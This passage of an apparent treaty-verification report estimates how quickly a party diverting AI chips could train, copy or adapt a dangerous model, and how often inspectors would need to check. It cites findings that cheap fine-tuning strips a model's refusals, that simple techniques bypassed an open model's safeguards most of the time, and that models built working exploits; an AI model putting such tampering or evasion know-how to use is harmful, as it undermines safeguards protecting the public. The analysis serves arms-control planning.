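The value of *C* for a large run is uncertain. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data, not on the size of the model. Bergsma and colleagues found the same using a different method, and both teams found that the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the data. For a run on 15 trillion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' law gives a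 critical size of 28 or 36 million tokens, depending on which published version of its constant is used. But they define the critical size as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than the minimum, while *C* is the size at which it needs 100% more. By the formula above, their critical size is a fifth of *C*, so *C* would be about 140 to 180 million tokens. This estimate extrapolates a long way from small models.

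In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly. They took copies of two models saved at different points in training, trained each copy for 2 billion more tokens at a range of batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch size that did not noticeably worsen the result. That size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, then levelled off at about 16.8 million tokens. A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during training. When the team did this, it got slightly better results than the original model in 43% fewer steps.

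The table applies the formula to the 54-day run, with steps still taking 5 seconds. The low value of *C* is Merrill and colleagues' plateau, a pessimistic choice because they also used a stricter definition. The high value comes from Zhang and colleagues' law.

| Tokens per step | Chips, relative to the original run | Days if *C* is 16.8 million | Days if *C* is 180 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1 | 54 | 54 |
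| 32 million | 2 | 40 | 29 |
| 64 million | 4 | 33 | 17 |
| 180 million | 11 | 29 | 9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 26 | 4 |

The high value is probably nearer the truth for a run with this much data, since Beam trained on 50 million tokens per step and performed as well as its developers had predicted from smaller models. If the high value is right, a party with 11 times as many chips could cut the run from 54 days to 9, but would use 84% more computing in total. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) warns that the largest practicable batch can be a poor choice because of this extra computing. A lawful developer would seldom accept the waste, but a violator trying to finish before an inspection might. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that the useful batch size varies with the training method and the quality the developer wants, so *C* has no single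 correct value.

### Communication between chips

Splitting the same batch among more chips shortens each training step, until the chips spend much of the step exchanging data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how far this can go.

Training time has an absolute minimum, set by delays that more hardware cannot remove. In each training step, data passes through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction and allow at least 9 microseconds for each, including communication. A model with 100 layers therefore needs at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, per step. At that speed, the 937,500 steps of the earlier example would take 56 minutes, so these delays are far too short to limit a run that takes weeks.

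A more practical limit is how fast chips can move data. As each chip's share of the work shrinks, arithmetic time falls faster than the time needed to exchange data, so the chips spend more of their time waiting. For a three-month run on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that efficiency starts to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that runs above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP are impossible. They warn that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. Epoch AI calculates that the batch-size law of Zhang and colleagues, published a few days before these estimates, would raise the point where efficiency starts to fall to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

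All the proposed treaty limits lie far below these figures, but a violator would not take three months if it could avoid it. In the model's simplified equations, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available. Turned round, they give the shortest efficient time for a run of *F* FLOP:

three months × √(*F* / (2 × 10²⁸)).

The minimum time for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run is about 2 days, using about 140,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. The equations usually assume a batch of 4 million tokens, and the minimum time is inversely proportional to batch size. With a batch of 16 million tokens, the run would take about 12 hours and use about 570,000 H100s. If the estimated size of the run were off by a factor of 10 to 100, these times would change by a factor of 3 to 10.

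Adding chips beyond that point would still shorten the run, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that efficiency typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips would make the run 60 to 70% faster instead of 100%. A party with 10,000 chips in a well-built cluster is far below either limit, so the number of chips largely determines how long its run takes.

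### Hardware failures

In ordinary large-scale training, one faulty chip can halt the whole run, because every step combines results from all the chips. The operator then has to replace or bypass the faulty machine and resume from the last saved copy of the weights. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour.

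Good engineering prevents most of the delay that failures could cause. Beam's cluster spent 77% of its time on useful training over the whole run, and 92.3% towards the end, after engineers had fixed the worst problems. A run that needed 12 days of uninterrupted computing would take 13 days at 92.3% and nearly 16 at 77%. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave failures out of their model, and Epoch AI regards them as an engineering problem that sets no fundamental limit.

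Some problems appear only when a cluster reaches its full size. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on 60 servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. When the team expanded from 16 servers to 60, training speed at first fell 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second. At one point, data loaded so slowly that the run took more than eight hours to start. Following the nuclear method would mean assuming that a violator had already tested its software on smaller runs, but such tests would not have revealed all of these problems, so the estimated time is probably somewhat too short.

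### Why reinforcement learning is harder to speed up

Developers of advanced models usually follow the first stage with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The model has to produce the attempts before it can learn from them, and it writes each one a token at a time because every token depends on those before it. More chips let a developer run more attempts in parallel, but they do much less to speed up any single attempt.

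For example, a model generating 100 tokens per second takes about 17 minutes to write an attempt of 100,000 tokens. If training needed 1,000 rounds, each based on fresh attempts by the latest version of the model, it would take nearly 12 days no matter how many chips the developer had.

Beam's reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s. It took longer than the first stage and ran on more chips, using more than twice as much chip time in total. The model made over 100 million attempts, with 110,000 in progress at once. If there were always that many in progress, the average attempt lasted about 44 minutes. Reflection avoided much of the wait for attempts to finish by updating the weights while others were still running, so the model learned partly from attempts by slightly older versions of itself.

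Smaller models can also take a long time to train. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs of about 7 days for models with 1.5 billion weights and 10 days for models with 7 or 32 billion, on 16 to 64 Nvidia H800 chips. Unusually long answers left other chips idle, and training the models to avoid them made the runs faster.

Bigger batches help here too, within limits. Li and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems. The model learned about as much from each answer at any batch size from 512 to 8,192 answers per update, provided they adjusted the size of the updates to match, but it learned less from each at 16,384. On a fixed set of chips, training with larger batches reached the target up to 29% sooner, because chips generate text more efficiently when working on many answers at once. But training with a batch 16 times the starting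 size took longer than with the starting size.

How much of this belongs in the conversion time depends on how the agreement defines the danger threshold. If the threshold is an amount of compute, the first stage alone can cross it. If it is a capability, the violator may also need some reinforcement learning, but nobody can say how much. Beam's abilities were still improving when its four weeks ended, and a violator might settle for less. A cautious inspectorate would therefore add no fixed allowance for reinforcement learning.

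### The shortest plausible run

The number of steps depends on how a developer divides its compute between a larger model and more data. By a common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per weight gives the best model for a given amount of training compute. Beam used about 1,000 tokens per active weight. A small model trained this way takes less compute to run afterwards than a larger one, but training it takes many more steps. The table uses 20 tokens per weight and 16 million tokens per step.

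The columns for 10,000 and 100,000 H100s use the faster arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume. The last column shows the shortest efficient training time with any number of chips, calculated from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations.

| Training compute | Steps | At Beam's 4 seconds per step | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Shortest efficient time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 114,000 | 5 days | 1.2 days | 4 hours | 4 hours |
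| 10²⁵ FLOP | 361,000 | 17 days | 12 days | 1.2 days | 12 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 million | 53 days | 117 days | 12 days | 1.6 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.6 million | 167 days | 3.2 years | 117 days | 5 days |

Twelve days is a sound minimum for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips. Finishing in that time requires each training step to take 2.8 seconds, which is not much faster than Beam's steps. Failures and lower efficiency would probably make a real run take several weeks, but a skilled team with tested software could come close to 12 days.

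The equivalent figure for 100,000 chips, 1.2 days, is less certain. The run would need steps of 0.28 seconds with batches of 16 million tokens, or 0.9 seconds with batches as large as Beam's, and either would be much faster than Beam's pace. With one-second steps and the same 16-million-token batches, the run would take about four days. An inspectorate should still plan for about one day, because no known limit rules it out.

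For 10,000 H100s moved to a ready hall, adding one to three weeks for installation raises the minimum time from 12 days to between 19 and 33 days.

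## Diverted chips when a capable model already exists

A party that already has a dangerous model can skip the training run, which accounts for at least 12 of those 19 to 33 days. The argument that inspectors would then have almost no time has four steps:

1. The party has the weights of a model that is dangerous or nearly so.
2. It can copy the weights and load them onto the diverted chips quickly.
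3. Running or adapting the model takes far less computing than training it did.
4. Therefore no practical schedule of visits is fast enough.

Copying a model is quick, and running it takes little compute. It is less clear that a dangerous enough model is available, and a large improvement to an existing model can take as much compute as training one.

### Published weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights. The leading one in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model, one with private weights, had reached the same score on an index of general ability. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3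 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates range from no clear gap to most of a year. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that K3.1 Pro scored higher on a different index at its October launch than every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide.

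The lag also seems longer for cyberattacks than for general ability. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

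All these comparisons use closed models that developers have announced. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

A short lag does not make a model dangerous, and whether any published model has passed the danger threshold depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the concern is cyberattacks, some arguably have. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits (attacks on flaws in software) without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but AISI has found similar abilities in another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares that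 model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one.

Scher and colleagues' treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and no published model is known to have passed that threshold. Under such an agreement, the near-zero conversion time would apply only to a party with a better model than any the public has.

### Stolen and lawfully held weights

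Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Inspectors would not detect it by counting chips, even if they counted every chip in the country.

AI laboratories publish little about how well they protect their model weights. One known precaution, which Anthropic adopted in 2025, is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. If the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying out one terabyte would take about nine days, giving security staff that long to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

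A few companies hold the most capable models and already run them on very large clusters. If one of these companies diverted chips, or its government did so with its help, the weights would be available from the first day without any theft. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would preserve access to current AI applications, so developers would presumably keep the models that run them.

Inspectors would know who these developers were and could set a shorter timeliness goal for them than for a country with no advanced model of its own. But inspectors could not safely make the difference very large, because that country might have a stolen copy of such a model.

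### Copying and loading

A trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits per weight is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

The largest open models take somewhat longer to transfer. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to the Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The same connection would transfer the 4-bit version in 19 minutes and the 16-bit version in 75 minutes. At one gigabit per second, the 4-bit version would take about three hours.

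Each group of chips that runs the model separately needs its own copy. Machines that have received the file can pass it on, so at 10 gigabits per second the number of copies of a one-terabyte model could double every 13 minutes. Ten doublings would produce more than a thousand copies in a little over two hours. The network inside a training cluster is usually much faster than that, so copying would usually take less time.

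The nuclear method would leave out most of this time anyway, because it doesn't count preparation. A party can download the weights and test the software on a few lawful chips long before it diverts any. The conversion time would then cover only loading the model onto the diverted chips and starting it, which might take minutes for one copy and, allowing for faults, a few hours for a whole cluster.

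### How many copies 10,000 chips can run

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each uses 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the text the model is working on. A party with 10,000 H100s could therefore run 625 copies. K3.1 Pro would not quite fit on 16 H100s even at 4 bits, but it would fit on three servers with eight H100s each, so 10,000 chips would run 416 copies.

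Each copy can work on many tasks at once. During Beam's reinforcement learning, each GB300 chip had roughly ten attempts in progress at a time, and over four weeks the average was about 340 finished attempts per chip per day. A GB300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100, so if capacity depends on memory alone, 10,000 H100s might handle about 29,000 attempts at once with a model like Beam. Beam has half a trillion weights, and a larger model would leave room for fewer attempts.

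Running a model takes very little arithmetic compared with training it. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, and a model needs about two operations per active weight, or 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. In one of AISI's tests, a model tries to break into a simulated corporate network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. At K3.1 Pro's rate, a full attempt would use about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a 10²⁵ FLOP training run uses as much arithmetic as nearly 500,000 attempts. Running a model uses the chips' arithmetic less efficiently than training does, so the ratio in chip time would be smaller, but still very large.

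Prices also suggest that these attacks need little compute. AISI estimates that a full attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Zhipu, although GLM-5.2 typically stalled at step 11 of 32. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, $1,000 pays for 400 hours on one H100, which a cluster of 10,000 H100s supplies in 2.4 minutes.

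### What adapting a model costs

The cheapest adaptation is to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that did this to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that tampering can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. A party able to divert 10,000 chips would presumably have both.

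Removing refusals only gives access to what a model can already do. Adding new abilities takes more compute, and K3.1 Pro is a good example of how much post-training can add. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute".

- **Before:** in July 2026 a joint British and American test of hacking ability gave K3 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).
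- **After:** on a different hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81% and K3 33%. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training to limit misuse, which lowered the new model's score from 90.5% (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The two releases were about three months apart (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), though some of the work may have begun before K3 came out. Moonshot doesn't say how many chips it used or for how long. The gains were also uneven. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 56% to 61%.

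Post-training on this scale can take more chip time than the first stage of training, as it did for Beam. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than making the model, but greatly improving its abilities often does not.

### Worst-case tests of adapted models

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, and compared them with other open models and with o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time.

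The adapted model almost never refused harmful requests, and its general abilities did not decline. Its dangerous abilities improved but did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices real help in creating known threats.

- In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.
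- On biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model.
- In hacking, it remained below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be well below "High".

OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the results and reached the same conclusion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This is the best published evidence that an existing model can still fall short of a danger threshold after a well-funded adaptation. The evidence is limited, though, because the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so the team did not expect dramatic further gains. The result is also sixteen months old, and K3.1 Pro now matches a closed model from June 2026, which puts it far ahead of anything available when OpenAI ran the tests.

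Similar tests of newer models would be more useful, but Casper and colleagues found no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. AISI tests open models after release, but it did not try to elicit the full capabilities of those it tested in July and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

### If the weights are public, what does diversion add?

If anyone can download a dangerous model, it is dangerous on lawful chips too. The world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents could in principle run about three million copies of a trillion-weight model. Another 625 copies on 10,000 diverted chips would make almost no difference, and a party that wanted them could rent the chips instead. On this view, the agreement has already failed to control the danger, and faster inspections of the diverted chips would not help.

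The objection holds if nobody checks what lawful chips are doing. It is much weaker under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, where monitors would check that chips in declared buildings run only acceptable work. Outside those buildings, a site with no more than 16 H100s could run one copy of a trillion-weight model without registering. Running 625 copies would take 625 such sites, or one diversion of 10,000 chips. Diversion would therefore let a party run many unmonitored copies at once, which it could not easily do otherwise.

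The significant quantity depends on how many copies of the model an attack needs. If it needs 100, the significant quantity is 1,600 H100s, and inspectors must be able to detect a loss of that size. If one copy is enough, the significant quantity is 16 H100s. Counting chips won't reliably detect a loss that small, however often inspectors do it, so the agreement has to control the model's weights instead.

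### If the existing model falls short

A model that is nearly dangerous still needs more training. The time this takes depends on how far short of dangerous the model is, which nobody can measure precisely in advance.

One estimate uses OpenAI's assumed budget. At $2.50 an hour, $1 million pays for 400,000 hours on one H100, or 40 hours on 10,000 of them. Ten million dollars would pay for 17 days on the same 10,000 chips. The table compares this estimate with the other cases.

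| Starting point | Work left after diversion | Time with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, chips used in place | Load the weights and start the copies | Minutes to hours |
| Dangerous model, chips moved to a ready hall | Install the servers, then load the weights | Perhaps a day for the first copy, one to three weeks for all |
| Model that needs $1 million to $10 million of adaptation | Post-training | 2 to 17 days |
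| Model that needs as much reinforcement learning as Beam | Post-training | More than four weeks |
| For comparison: plutonium metal | Shape it into bomb components | 7 to 10 days |

The post-training times assume the chips are already installed. They may also be too short, because reinforcement learning is hard to speed up by adding chips.

Moving the chips delays a party less if it only wants to run a model than if it wants to train one. A training cluster has to work as a whole, but a copy of a trillion-weight model can run on two connected servers. The party can start the first copy as soon as two servers have power, and add more copies as technicians install more servers. It could also spread the servers across many small buildings, because separate copies don't need fast connections to each other.

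### Closer to a finished component than to metal

Plutonium metal has the shortest conversion time in the IAEA's table, but a state still has to cast and machine it into weapon components. A party with a dangerous model and working chips has no comparable work left. It is more like a state that already has the finished components, which the table leaves out because their conversion time would be zero.

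The IAEA allows a detection time of up to about three times the conversion time. If loading a whole cluster took six hours, inspectors would have up to about 18 hours, so even daily visits would be too slow. No practical schedule of visits is therefore fast enough for chips used in place with a model that is already dangerous, and only continuous monitoring could meet the deadline. If the model needs weeks of further training, frequent visits could still work.

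Even when the conversion time is near zero, harm may come later. The hypothetical cyberattack described earlier took two weeks after the copies started running. As in the nuclear method, the conversion time excludes such later stages, so those two weeks would give responders extra time.

### Limits on post-training

The thresholds for new training don't restrict models that already exist. Several published models exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' treaty, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is meant to stop developers from making such models much more capable.

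The limit would prohibit a serious attempt at adaptation. A million dollars' worth of H100 time comes to about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, nearly six times the limit of 10²³. Reinforcement learning often runs less efficiently, but the total would probably still exceed the limit. The limit would not stop anyone from removing a model's refusals. At $200 of computing, that would take about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the limit and below the 10²² at which the treaty starts to monitor training.

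The limit also gives inspectors a very short deadline. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 diverted H100s would pass 10²³ FLOP in seven hours, or in under three with the faster arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume. As with new training, an inspectorate could plan for an end point somewhat beyond the limit. The $10 million adaptation, for example, would pass the limit on the first day but take another 16 days to finish.

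The treaty's registration rules restrict running models as well as training them. K3.1 Pro needs about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which is over MIRI's revised limit of 1,280. A site that held all of it in high-bandwidth memory would therefore have to register. A trillion-weight model at 8 bits would fit in an unregistered site, and further compression might bring K3.1 Pro under the limit too.

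### Keeping weights private, or deleting them

An agreement could ban developers from publishing models above some level of capability. Governments have been reluctant to do this. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models left out open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

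A ban on publication has to come before the dangerous release, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that users downloaded gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

Developers can instead try to publish models that are hard to misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that any safeguard in such a model has to survive retraining by an attacker. Researchers have needed very little retraining to break leading methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. A newer idea is to train selected abilities into separate parts of the model and withhold those parts at release, but researchers have so far shown this only in small models.

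Removing dangerous material before training seems to work better, at least for some subjects. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, although it had little effect in gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. K3.1 Pro's 81% suggests Moonshot's filtering had only a modest effect.

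The strictest option for models that are still private is for every developer to delete its most capable ones. A violator would then have to start from the best published model, which would lengthen the breakout time, the time a party needs to reach the forbidden end point from what it may lawfully hold. Deletion would set the starting point back about three months by Raschka's measure, and six or seven months by Barry's measure of hacking ability. These figures describe how long open developers took to catch up during a race, so a violator with 10,000 chips might need more time or less. The people who built the deleted models would also still have some of the knowledge of how to build them.

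Deletion is also nearly impossible to verify. Inspectors can watch a developer erase its servers, but the developer could keep a copy of the model on a single hidden drive. Deletion would still leave fewer places from which someone could steal the weights, and it would be effective for parties that complied. But an inspectorate would have to assume that any developer that once held a dangerous model still does.

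## Diverted chips when research is still needed

Some parties could not just load weights or start a tested training program, because they would not yet know how to build the forbidden system. The IAEA's conversion times assume that workers have already tested every process, which is reasonable for a bomb because several states have built one. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can have tested how to train one. If an agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, the conversion time has to include any research that still needs the diverted chips.

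### How much computing research uses

Developers use much more computing for research than for training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split at MiniMax, Z.ai (Zhipu) and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final training runs from the FLOP each model needed and assumed chip efficiencies and rental prices. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier estimate.

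| Company | Period | Spending on computing for R&D | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. All three shares are uncertain, especially MiniMax's. About 40% of its estimated training cost is for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though that is too low because the total still includes research on them.

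These figures measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so research accounts for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. Spending is the better guide for a timeliness goal because it tracks chip time. If a diverted chip sits idle for days while an engineer fixes a bug, inspectors still have those days to notice that it is missing.

Suppose the final run takes 12 days on 10,000 H100s, the minimum estimated earlier for 10²⁵ FLOP. At the three companies' ratios, the research and the run together would take 53 to 125 days on the same chips. In the earlier invented example, experiments took three times as much computing as the final run, which is slightly below the lowest of the three ratios.

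A real project could fall well outside that range. A company's research budget also covers work on other products and later models, which a violator could skip. But these companies were mostly improving methods that already worked. A party attempting something new might need far more experiments and might fail. Extra chips would not always help, since researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

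Experiments that fit on lawful chips would count as preparation and shorten the conversion time. At OpenAI's ratio, the experiments in this example take 113 days. If two thirds of that work fitted on lawful chips, the party would need the diverted chips for about 50 days, including the final run.

### Why followers need fewer experiments

A company at the frontier has to test many ideas to find the few that work at scale. A company behind it can learn from published results and rumours, train on the leader's outputs, or study how the leader's model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to look. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs.

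The evidence for this is weak. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's.

Still, an inspectorate could not safely assume that a follower would be delayed by research it might be able to copy. Once any developer has built the forbidden system, others will have a much better idea of how to build it, even if they never obtain the weights. At the extreme, a follower would need no experiments of its own and, in the example above, could finish in 12 days.

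### A hidden project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a much longer estimate. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, put nearly all chips in data centers that both can audit, and make AI research public. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement.

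The group also modelled what would happen if China hid some of its chips and kept developing AI in secret. The result depends on how many chips it hides, how much it learns from other people's research, how fast computing and better algorithms produce more capable AI, and whether anyone finds the project.

The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, uses a slightly higher figure of 1.5%. The table converts the estimates using the scenario's world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start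 of 2029.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Branch of the scenario with a covert project | about 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median before allowing for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| 80% confidence interval | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Alexander's summary | 3 million | 1.5% |

Recent smuggling suggests that even the highest of these shares is possible. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up about 3% of all the computing power sold by then, or less than 2% excluding the shipments that investigators and reporters have traced. But the smugglers had an easier task because no inspectorate was tracking the chips.

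In the branch with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the project would match top human experts at almost all mental work in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. Most of the time until then goes on finding out what to train, and individual training runs account for little of it. With 500,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 58 days, and even one of 10²⁸ would take about 19 months.

The group estimates a roughly 10% chance that such a project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement itself would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

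All these figures are judgements about a situation that has never occurred. Larsen (2026) acknowledges in *Plan A* that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Forecasts of when AI will match people also have a poor record. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would do so in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040 (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025).

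### Could one year of work take more than ten?

One reader objected that the hidden project is implausibly slow. The pause begins only about a year before developers would otherwise have reached superintelligence, and the agreement makes research public. It is hard to see why a project that started so close to superintelligence, with access to everyone else's results, would need more than a decade.

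The group replied that computing drives progress and the hidden project would have very little of it. Before the deal, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would have been doing AI research, which is 200 times as many as the project would have. The project would have about a thirtieth of the computing of a single leading developer. The group also wants lawful developers to improve their models mainly by adding chips, because a hidden project can copy better algorithms but not the data centers that hold those chips.

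How convincing this is depends on how fast algorithms keep improving. Suppose the remaining work would take the project *W* years with today's algorithms, and the computing needed falls by a factor of *k* each year. The project then finishes after

ln(1 + *W* × ln *k*) / ln *k*

years. If the remaining work is one year of a leading developer's computing, *W* is 30. If it is one year of the whole world's AI research, *W* is 200.

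| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Years if *W* is 30 | Years if *W* is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 200 |
| 1.26-fold (tenfold in a decade) | 9 | 17 |
| 1.58-fold (a hundredfold in a decade) | 6 | 10 |
| 1.73-fold (threefold every two years) | 5 | 9 |
| 3-fold | 3 | 5 |

This calculation is crude because it treats research as a fixed amount of computing. But it shows that the reader and the group could both be reasoning correctly from different assumptions. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the recent pace, the hidden project would need three to five years. A timeline of more than a decade is plausible only if progress slows greatly.

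The AI Futures Project expects algorithmic progress to slow. In a discussion with readers, it imagined a hidden project with 100,000 chips that improved its algorithms ten- to a hundredfold over ten years, which corresponds to the second and third rows of the table. Publishing all research should reduce the incentive to do research, since competitors could copy the results at once, but the group accepts that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. One critic doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than half. At half the recent pace, the hidden project would finish in five to nine years.

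The same critic argued that AI chips probably mostly fail after about five years of use, and that the hidden project could not easily buy new ones. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, the project would get less computing from 13 years of use than from five years with every chip working. This would hurt a slow project most, because it would have few chips left when the better algorithms arrived.

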